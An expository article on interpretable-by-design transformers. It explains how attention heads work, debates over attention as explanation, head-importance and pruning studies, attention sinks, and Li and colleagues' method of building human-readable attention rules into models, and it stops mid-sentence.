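# Human-readable attention patterns as a way to build interpretable language models

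## What an attention head computes and what interpretability by design means

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each word in a text, the head computes a weight for every word in the text and draws information from each in proportion to its weight. When researchers print these weights as a table, they sometimes recognise a simple rule, which is called a human-readable attention pattern. For example, one head may draw information for almost every word from the word just before it, while another draws it from other occurrences of the same word.

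Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Most interpretability work on attention patterns examines them in models that have already been trained. In a smaller line of work, researchers pick a rule they understand and force an attention head to follow it, so they know something about the model before examining it. How much they know depends on what an attention pattern determines inside the network and on how much they require of an explanation.

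### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table learned during training. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer as a model for machine translation, with vectors of 512 numbers. They added a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position, because nothing else in the design represents word order.

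The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The original encoder, the half of the translation model that processes the source sentence, has six. In each layer, eight attention heads first move information between tokens in parallel. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512.

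Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the vector they receive rather than overwriting it, apart from a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. Later layers can use whatever earlier layers added, which stays there until another layer cancels it. Feed-forward networks process each token separately, so attention is the only place in a transformer where one token can affect another, which makes it an attractive place to start interpreting the model.

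### One head, worked by hand

From each token's vector a head computes three shorter ones, by multiplying it with three matrices that training has set. They are the query, the key and the value, and in the original model each has 64 numbers. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up) gives a score for that pair of tokens. The value holds what the head will pass on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

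$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that sum to one: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

For example, a small head with d = 4 could process the three-token text "photo shows photo". The first "photo" has the query (2, 0, 0, 0). Both occurrences of "photo" have the key (2, 0, 0, 0), which means that this head ignores position, and "shows" has the key (0, 2, 0, 0). The dot products of the first token's query with the three keys are 4, 0 and 4, and dividing by √4 = 2 gives scaled scores of 2, 0 and 2. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the exponentials sum to about 15.78, and the attention weights are about 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. A person looking at that row would say that "photo" attends to "photo".

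The head uses these weights to average the tokens' values. Suppose each "photo" has the value (1, 0) and "shows" has the value (0, 1). The head's output for the first token is then 0.47 × (1, 0) + 0.06 × (0, 1) + 0.47 × (1, 0), or about (0.94, 0.06), nearly all of it from the two occurrences of "photo". If the weights stay the same but the values change to (0, 0) for each "photo" and (0, 10) for "shows", the output becomes roughly (0, 0.6). A person reading the attention pattern would still call this a same-word head, but its entire output now comes from the token with 6 percent of the attention. A table of weights shows how much weight the head gives each token, but not the values that determine what information it passes on.

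Elhage and colleagues make the separation explicit by rewriting the formula. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts each head's result back to full length before the head adds it to the residual stream. If x_j is the residual stream at token j and A_ij the weight that token i gives to token j, the head adds to token i the sum

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Of the head's matrices, only the query and key matrices are used to compute A. The value and output matrices, the head's value path, alone determine what it extracts from a token and in what form it delivers it. Elhage and colleagues also show that the heads in a layer act independently and their outputs are added together, although Vaswani and colleagues had written them as one joined operation. This makes it reasonable to talk about a single head's job. In the formula, however, x_j is the residual stream at the position of "photo", which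 after a few layers can hold a good deal of information from elsewhere in the text.

The division by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores of 8 or more are common with 64 entries. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push softmax into a region where its slope is close to zero, so training can hardly adjust the attention weights. In the small example, removing the division lowers the weight on "shows" from 0.06 to below 0.01.

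The example also lets each token draw on the whole text, as an encoder does. Models that generate text one token at a time must not use later tokens, so they set the scores of those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Engineers call this masking. In such a model, the first "photo" could attend only to itself, and the same-word pattern would first appear in the row of the third token. Masking other pairs of tokens can force a head to follow a rule that a person has picked.

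### An older kind of attention

Attention is older than the transformer, and the best-known dispute about interpreting it concerned its earlier use in recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a text token by token, updating an internal state at each step. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) added an attention layer to such a network. For each word of the translation, the layer took a weighted sum of the states belonging to the source words. Plots of the weights often lined up words with their translations, and the habit of reading attention as a view into the model goes back to plots like these. But each state already held information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around its own.

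Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined mostly classifiers of this recurrent type. In a classifier that judges film reviews, a recurrent encoder produces one state per word, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of the states, and an output layer turns the resulting vector into a verdict. They tested the common assumption that the words with high weights are responsible for the verdict, and found little support for it. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputed their test on the same kind of model. Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that most of the debate that followed stayed with such classifiers. These have one attention mechanism, while a transformer has many.

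For a 100-token review, the recurrent classifier produces 100 attention weights, and its output layer receives only the average they define. The standard version of BERT, a Google transformer used in many studies of attention, has 144 heads. Each head produces a 100-by-100 table of weights, for a total of 1.44 million, and most of what the heads produce passes through further layers before it affects any output. A result about one kind of model therefore does not automatically carry over to the other.

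The question also changes, from which words a classifier's prediction rested on to what role a given head plays. Bastings and Filippova argue that model developers asking the first question should not use attention at all, because other methods measure each input word's effect along the entire path to the output. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) used only recurrent encoders after preliminary experiments on BERT-like models gave little hope that any single layer or head would provide explanations people find convincing. Bastings and Filippova do consider the second question legitimate, and built-in patterns belong to that line of work.

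### Interpretable by design, explained afterwards, or reverse-engineered

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) sorts interpretability work into three approaches. An inherently interpretable model, such as a decision tree, needs no separate explanation because its structure is the explanation. Post hoc explanation applies a separate method to a trained model. SHAP, for instance, divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned, which Elhage and colleagues compare to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In 2021 they succeeded with models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, which they had found much harder to understand.

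Kadem and Zheng say that the borders between post hoc explanation, reverse engineering and interpretability by design are not sharp, and work on attention falls into all three categories. They class merely inspecting a trained model's weights as post hoc explanation. Switching a head off to see what changes is a reverse-engineering method. A head that has to follow a stated rule from the start is arguably interpretable by design.

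The best-known argument for interpretability by design is in Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that always agreed with a black box could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, the user can't tell which 10 percent to distrust. It may also compute the same outputs in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race played a part in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal record, so the fitted model could mimic the scores without computing them as COMPAS does.

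Rudin also gives an example in which two attention maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", look essentially the same. The maps show where the network takes its information from, but not what it does with that information. An attention head's weights have the same limitation because they leave out the values.

Models that are interpretable by design are often expected to perform worse, because constraining a model's form rules out some of the functions it could otherwise have learned. Kadem and Zheng still describe reduced capability as a normal, though not universal, consequence. Rudin says it is a myth that this trade-off is necessary. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, needs more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts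 an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts none. In a project on power failures in New York, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other, and the larger gains came from reading the model to find and fix errors in the data.

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect such cases. A limited set of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and the larger that collection of models, the more likely it is to contain one that people can understand. Rudin presents this as a suspicion, so it is a reason to search for such a model but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Her strongest evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, and text has no such columns. The closest example to a language model in her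 paper is a network for classifying birds, which compares parts of a picture with stored examples of beaks and feathers and does about as well as the opaque network it is based on. She grants that such models take more computation and expertise to build. Her argument doesn't establish how much a readable constraint would hurt a transformer's performance, which can only be learned by imposing the constraint and measuring the result.

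### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse is also possible. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote can supply a reason that sounds right for each decision of another model, though nothing ties these reasons to how the other model works. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case if a judge relies on it when deciding about a prisoner. Faithful but implausible explanations are less familiar. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that was picking up on the word "portable"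 printed in the image, a sign of which machine had taken the picture. An explanation that highlighted this word would have been faithful, but a radiologist would have thought it absurd.

An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people could recognise a faithful explanation only if they already understood the model.

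Researchers test for faithfulness indirectly, and each test rests on an assumption. One is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Another is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar outputs. For heat maps over words, including attention maps, the assumption is that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. A researcher can then erase the words that the map ranks highest and check whether the model's decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg collect these assumptions from the literature without endorsing them all, and it is plainly doubtful that words contribute independently in language. Because an explanation simplifies, a determined critic will nearly always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore assess how faithful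 an explanation is for a particular task or range of inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other, even for the models Rudin prefers. They give attention as an example where such a claim has been challenged.

### The proposal, and how much of a model it covers

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) make the most direct version of the proposal for transformers in *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation*. People study the attention tables of a trained model, write down the regularities they find as rules about pairs of tokens, and force heads to obey those rules. Li and colleagues present this as a way to make interpretability "an inherent attribute of the neural models", with patterns that people can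 recognise "revealing insights regarding a subset of parameters in the model". They write that "we know with certainty" what information each constrained head encodes, and that the resulting models are "arguably" more interpretable than ordinary transformers.

The certainty applies to the attention weights. If a head must follow the same-word rule, "photo" can draw only on occurrences of "photo". The value path determines what information the head takes from those occurrences, and the rule doesn't constrain how training sets that path. If researchers impose the rule with a mask, training also determines how the head divides its attention among the permitted tokens.

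Readable attention patterns would explain only a small subset of the original transformer's weights. In each encoder layer, the query, key, value and output matrices have 512 × 512 entries each, taken over all eight heads, and the two feed-forward matrices have 512 × 2,048 each. That comes to about 3.1 million weights. Only the query and key matrices shape an attention pattern, and they hold about half a million weights, or one sixth of the total. If half the heads carry a readable rule, the readable share is one twelfth. If every head carries one, as in some of the models that Li and colleagues trained, five sixths of the layer's weights are still as opaque as in any other transformer. The embedding table has roughly as many weights as all six encoder layers together.

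Counting weights is a crude way to measure understanding, and it may understate what the proposal could achieve. Information passes between tokens only through attention, so a rule for that routing could constrain a model's behaviour by more than its share of the parameters. However, Li and colleagues could not interpret the patterns of some of the heads that mattered most to their trained models. They repeat an earlier hypothesis that such heads work with others to perform complex linguistic operations, and leave it to future work.

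## Which heads matter and what patterns they show

Li and colleagues reported that they could not interpret some of the heads that mattered most. This finding combines two kinds of analysis. In one, researchers estimate how much a model's performance depends on a head, and in the other, they look for a rule in the head's attention weights. Both were developed around 2019, on translation models and on BERT. Anyone who wants to build readable patterns into a model needs both, because imposing a rule is of little use unless heads that follow it contribute to the model's performance.

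### How researchers measure a head's importance

The simplest method is ablation: switch a head off and see how much worse the model gets. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, so that an attention layer computes

$$\sum_h \xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x)$$

where Att_h(x) is what head h adds to the residual stream. Every ξ_h is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head. Kadem and Zheng describe a later variant, mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset instead of with zero. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, used a milder intervention. In a text of L tokens, they set all of a head's attention weights to 1/L, which wipes out the pattern but keeps the value path running. That comes closest to testing the pattern itself,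 because the head still passes on information and loses only its choice of tokens.

Testing heads one at a time takes one evaluation of the model per head, or 144 for the standard BERT. Testing every combination of BERT's heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ evaluations. To decide which heads to remove together, Michel and colleagues used a cheaper score, the first-order Taylor estimate. If the loss (the model's error on an example) changes roughly in a straight line as ξ_h goes from 1 to 0, then the slope at ξ_h = 1 approximates the effect of removing the head. A head's importance is the average size of this slope:

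$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

The second form follows from the chain rule and is the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Suppose the output is (0.94, 0.06), as for the same-word head earlier, and the gradient is (−0.5, 1). The dot product is −0.41, so removing the head would raise the loss by an estimated 0.41. Taking the absolute value for each example keeps cases where the head helps from cancelling out cases where it hurts. One forward and one backward pass per example give the scores of all heads at once, so the method is no slower than training. Michel and colleagues found that removing heads in the order of these scores preserved performance better than removing them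 in the order given by the one-at-a-time ablations.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training choose the heads. They gave each head a gate g_h, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and continued training a finished translation model with a penalty on open gates. A plain count of open gates has no useful slope for training to follow. They therefore made each gate a random variable with some probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the sum of the probabilities that the gates are not 0:

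$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0)\bigr)$$

A larger λ closes more gates, and almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. The method needs another round of training for each value of λ, but it evaluates the heads jointly.

### What the pruning experiments found

Michel and colleagues tested a large version of the original transformer that translates English into French and has 16 heads in each attention layer. It scored 36.05 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. One at a time, they removed each of the 96 heads that process the source sentence. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it.

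They then removed several heads at once, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20 percent of its heads with no noticeable damage. A BERT model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another could lose about 40 percent, and one that classifies sentiment could lose up to 60 percent. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. The effect also depended on the layer. Most layers worked about as well with a single head, but keeping only the best head in the last layer that links the translation to the source sentence lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points.

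Voita and colleagues worked with smaller translation models whose encoders have 48 heads. On one English–Russian dataset, their gates turned off 38 of the 48 heads, which lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film and television subtitles, where sentences average eight tokens, the gates turned off 44 heads and BLEU fell by 0.25. They also found three functions among the important heads.

A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbour, either the previous or the next token, at least 90 percent of the time. A syntactic head gives its largest weight to a grammatically related word, and does so at least 10 percent more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common distance. On the subtitles, the best head for linking objects to their verbs was right 84 percent of the time, while the fixed-distance rule was right 46 percent of the time. The remaining function, attending to rare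 words, belonged to one head in the first layer. On subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66 percent of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83 percent. These figures exclude sentences containing only very common words.

When Voita and colleagues pruned heads by closing gates, the heads with these functions lasted longest. A model with 17 heads left still had every function. Kadem and Zheng report that this study found positional heads to be among the least important, but it found the opposite. The study is the best early evidence for building readable patterns into models, because the heads its translation model needed most were largely ones people could describe.

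Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same few heads in the same layers, but these did worse than the pruned models. With 26 heads in total instead of 144, the pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the one trained from scratch scored 28.41, against 29.6 for the full model. They conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts out with only a few. So we can know which heads survive pruning without knowing how to train a model that needs only those heads.

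### The patterns people have recognised

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT and measured where each of its 144 heads attended. Four heads gave more than half of their attention, on average, to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next token. Most of these heads were in the earlier layers.

Separators and punctuation received far more attention. BERT's input format places a separator after each text. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to these separators. A passage typically has two of them among its 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given them 1/64 of the attention. Heads in the deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

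To test for grammar, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a simple classifier whose prediction for a given word is the other word that receives the most attention. They compared these predictions with annotated newspaper sentences. Their baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each grammatical relation.

| Relation | Best head, % correct | Fixed distance, % correct |
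|---|---|---|
| Verb and its particle ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Noun and its determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Verb and its passive auxiliary | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and its adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun inside a compound noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb and its subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
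| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The 99.1 percent for particles is only modestly better than the baseline of picking the neighbouring word, and for compound nouns the head does no better than the baseline. The direct-object head is much more impressive, because no fixed distance gets even half of the cases right. No single head covers all of grammar. The scores also leave out attention to the special markers, so a head could put most of its attention on a separator and still count as a direct-object head if the verb received the next largest share.

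The evidence for same-word patterns is less systematic. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two BERT models, one rating how similar two sentences are and one judging whether the first implies the second, relied on the same pair of heads. When they checked random inputs by hand, they saw high weights on words that appeared in both sentences, but they did not measure how consistently this happened. Clark and colleagues found a related head that links a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention. It chose the correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for picking the nearest mention with the same main word and 69 percent for a small set of hand-written rules.

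Kovaleva and colleagues also sorted the tables by how they look as images. Vertical stripes come from attention to the special markers, and diagonal lines from attention to neighbouring tokens. Some tables show both. A block pattern appears when the input has two sentences and tokens attend within their own sentence. They called all other tables heterogeneous. They labelled about 400 tables by hand and trained an image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86. The heterogeneous class made up between 32 and 61 percent of tables, depending on the task. They expected this class to hold most of the interpretable linguistic information, because attention to neighbours and separators seemed too simple to explain much.

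*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found little support for that expectation. It compared these classes with the heads that consistently survived pruning, and the correlation between surviving and being heterogeneous was only 0.015. Many of the important heads were diagonal, which agrees with Voita and colleagues' finding that heads attending to neighbouring tokens are among the most useful, even though a linguist can learn very little from them.

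Kovaleva and colleagues give the opposite example, a meaningful pattern that makes no difference. They searched BERT for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Two of the 144 heads stood out, although their average weight on the right pair was only about 0.2. Both scored above the 99th percentile, but one or two heads out of 144 always will. Disabling either head did not reduce accuracy on any of the tasks. Some heads were harmful. Making a single head's weights equal raised accuracy by up to 1.2 percentage points, and doing this to the whole first layer raised it by 3.2 points on one task.

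### Larger models

People could look through BERT's 144 heads by hand, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128. So later work relies less on people spotting patterns and more on automatic methods, some of which ignore the attention weights.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used another network to inspect the attention patterns. They trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of attention tables, using 72 million tables from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with up to 15 billion parameters. The image model worked nearly as well on tables from a StarCoder2 model it had not seen, so the patterns recur across model sizes. Using the patterns alone, the researchers could predict with 55 to 70 percent accuracy, depending on the task, whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java code correctly.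 The patterns therefore carry some information about performance, but not much at the lower end of that range.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, instead selected heads by what they write to the residual stream. They represent a concept such as "French" as a vector and score each head by how closely its output points in the same direction, which takes one forward pass per input. For the concepts they tried, 3 to 10 heads were enough. In a Gemma 2 model with 208 heads, reversing the sign of the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads for "French" cut the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85 percent to under 2 percent. The method found these heads without using their attention patterns, which might not have revealed what the heads do.

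Researchers also found roles that depend on several heads. An induction head, for example, relies on a head in an earlier layer to continue a repeated sequence. In many large models, however, the most common pattern is simpler, with most of the attention going to a token that has hardly any meaning. BERT already had another form of this pattern.

### Attention sinks

Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to separators was a way for a BERT head to do nothing. In the direct-object head, objects attended to their verbs, while non-nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention weight on separators hardly affected BERT's output. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) later excluded the part of the weights that cannot affect a head's output, recounted Kovaleva and colleagues' classes, and found fewer vertical stripes and more blocks.

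In models that generate text, the token that draws heavy attention, called an attention sink, is usually the first one, often a marker for the beginning of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks across these models, including small ones, and showed that they emerge during training. A sink typically has a very small value vector, so the head's output stays small however much weight the token receives.

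Softmax encourages this because a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant. If the head spreads its weight over ordinary words, it adds an average of their values to the residual stream, which is noise. If it puts all its weight on a token whose value is close to zero, it adds almost nothing.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved this for a simple task. Each sequence has a start token, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero. The value path must preserve the content of ordinary tokens for use at the trigger, so any attention to them at other positions would produce a nonzero output. Only the start token can receive attention there without causing this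 error. As the error of a single-layer model approaches zero, the attention weight on the start token must therefore approach one at every non-trigger position. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer.

The result no longer holds when the weights don't have to sum to one. Ran-Milo constructed a head that replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. This head solves the same task with no weight on the start token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also reports no sinks in language models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently.

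A smaller change is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax. If three tokens each have a score of −4, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, while the modified version gives each about 0.017, or 0.05 in total. In a simplified model with one relevant token per sequence, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that ordinary softmax forces heads with no relevant token to attend to irrelevant ones, and that this variant reduces the problem. This is useful for readability because low weights can then mean that the head is inactive.

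Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are also useful. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and over many layers and long texts the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Heads that do nothing slow this down. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Google's Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the model if they had removed the start token. In small models they trained on texts of different lengths, sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common with longer texts. Their argument is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof, which explains why an inactive softmax head needs a sink, and it adds a reason why inactive heads would help a model.

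Barbero and colleagues counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token at least 80 percent of its attention on average. By this measure, sinks made up 46 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. The rate varies considerably between model families. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that an average weight of just 0.077 on the first token was enough to put a head in the top 15 percent. Later tokens can also act as attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports secondary sinks deep inside the long reasoning texts of DeepSeek and Qwen models, in one case at tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. They were weak or absent in small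 base models.

A sink is about as easy to read as a pattern can be, but the rule "attend to the first token" would describe nearly all of such a head's attention while explaining almost nothing about what it contributes. Barbero and colleagues examine a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. The apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token the smallest. Averaging this head's attention over ordinary text would therefore mostly hide the rare case in which it contributes most.

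Not every sink head is dispensable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried 12 ways to detect inactive heads in 14 models, then set the outputs of the detected heads to zero for each input. On average, they could switch off 12 percent of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1 percent of the original. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could switch off less than 5 percent. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was the size of its output relative to other heads in its layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention to the first token identified only 8.6 percent of heads as removable, while Barbero and colleagues classed 46 percent as sinks. The two studies used different texts and thresholds, but the gap suggests that many sink heads, like the apostrophe head, are still active on some tokens.

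### Where importance scores fail

Heads that do the same job can mask each other's importance. Suppose a model needs information from at least one of two heads, A and B, and its loss is max(0, 1 − ξ_A − ξ_B). The loss is 0 with both heads on, stays at 0 when either is removed, and rises to 1 when both are. Both heads therefore appear useless under one-at-a-time ablation. They also appear useless under the Taylor estimate, because the slope is zero when both are on. Learned gates would close one head and keep the other, but the choice is arbitrary, so a readable head that remains may be only one of several that could have done the job.

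Real models behave similarly. In Michel and colleagues' translation model, 88 of the 96 encoder heads could each be removed without a significant difference, yet the model could not lose much more than a fifth of its heads without getting worse. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found that removing any one strong sink head from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 or Qwen3 models barely changed MMLU accuracy. When they pruned Llama 3.1 8B by a quarter, starting with the strongest sinks, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3 to 63.1 percent, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Heads can therefore look far more dispensable on a short-answer benchmark than on ordinary text. Katzy and colleagues saw accuracy rise by up to 13.6 percent when they removed a few selected heads from StarCoder2,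 and collapse when they removed too many.

A head's importance also depends on the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Ran-Milo both cite a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. A researcher who tested it only on Wikipedia would conclude that it does nothing. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) summarises recent work with learned gates as finding that a head's contribution can depend on the context and on the other heads.

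Kadem and Zheng point out that later layers can compensate for a missing head, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the head was unused. Methods that involve further training allow even more adjustment. As Voita and colleagues removed heads by closing their gates, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations, taking over from the heads that had been removed. The researchers had frozen the decoder to stop functions from moving there. Unlike ablation, which shows which heads a model needs before any further training, their experiment shows which heads it can learn to do without.

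Ablation can also make a head look more important than it is, because it puts the model into states that did not occur in training. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, later layers come to depend on it. Setting the output to zero then causes damage even though the head carried no information about the text. Mean ablation reduces this problem by leaving the usual vector in place. This distortion may partly explain the jump in perplexity that Sok and colleagues saw, since they set outputs to zero and made no correction afterwards, but they did not test this.

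Barbero and colleagues' experiments with the start token show how large such an effect can be. They trained one small model with the token always in first place, and it reached a loss of 2.69. Removing the token at test time raised the loss to 7.56. A similar model that had never had a fixed start token reached 2.70 without it, using whatever word came first as its sink. The token was therefore not necessary, and removing it raised the first model's loss because the rest of that model had adapted to it.

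## Reading patterns from a trained model and building them into a new one

Li and colleagues looked for rules in a trained model's most important heads and checked each rule on more data. Then they constrained heads in other models to follow the rules that passed.

They tried this on two tasks. In extractive summarisation, a model picks the sentences that best represent an article. Their summariser, BERTSum, is BERT followed by a classifier that labels each sentence as in or out of the summary. They trained it on CNN/DM, a collection of about 300,000 news articles with short highlights, and cut off each article after 512 tokens. In topic segmentation, a model finds the places where a text moves to a new topic. They used Cross-Segment BERT, which takes the 128 tokens on either side of a possible boundary and predicts whether the topic changes there. They trained it on WikiSection, a collection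 of 19,500 Wikipedia articles about cities in which section headings mark the true boundaries.

### From important heads to written rules

Li and colleagues estimated each head's importance with a variant of the Taylor method, adding up the gradient of the loss over all of the head's parameters. They then examined the top three heads in each layer (36 of 144 in BERTSum). For each task, they picked five validation examples at random and looked at the attention of fewer than half the tokens in each. This took less than an hour per task.

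*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool they used, a display that shows all heads in a grid, shaded by importance. A user picks a head, clicks on a word and sees where that word's attention goes. Summarisation researchers in the same group started with the most important heads of BERTSum and worked downwards. They noticed that the word "photo" in one article attended almost entirely to other occurrences of "photo", and tried more articles to see whether this was general. In other important heads, words attended mostly to their own sentence or to the words next to them. The researchers saw the same behaviour in RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT.

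So the people who read these heads knew the task well and belonged to the group that built the tool. An hour is little time to spend finding a rule, but nobody knows how many rules they missed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this would take extensive user studies. They also considered automating the search by scoring a predefined list of rules, but argue that people can find patterns that would be hard to list in advance, because there are unlimited possible rules. In this case, though, earlier studies of BERT had already described heads that attend to neighbouring tokens and blocks of attention within one sentence.

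Their definition of an interpretable pattern is short. A pattern is interpretable if and only if a predicate can model it, meaning a yes-or-no rule P(x_i, x_j) about a token x_i and a token x_j to which it may attend. They wrote down these predicates:

| Pattern | P(x_i, x_j) is true when | Where it appeared in BERT | How they built it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | x_j is the same token as x_i, and x_i occurs more than once | Several heads, more prominent in summarisation | Mask |
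| Same sentence | both are in the same sentence (in segmentation, on the same side of the boundary) | Middle and upper layers | Mask |
| Previous token | j = i − 1 | Lower layers | Fixed weights |
| Next token | j = i + 1 | Lower layers | Fixed weights |

Any attention table fits the literal definition, because a predicate could list every pair with a high weight, though the list would run to thousands of entries. The limit in practice is that the people reading the patterns only write down rules they can state in a few words. The definition also doesn't distinguish between pairs that satisfy a rule. If "photo" occurs ten times, the same predicate would describe a head that spreads its attention over all ten and a head that always picks the first.

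### Global relevance

Five articles are too few to rule out coincidence, so Li and colleagues tested each rule on the whole validation set, which for CNN/DM has 13,368 articles. Their measure is the global relevance of a pattern P for a head h:

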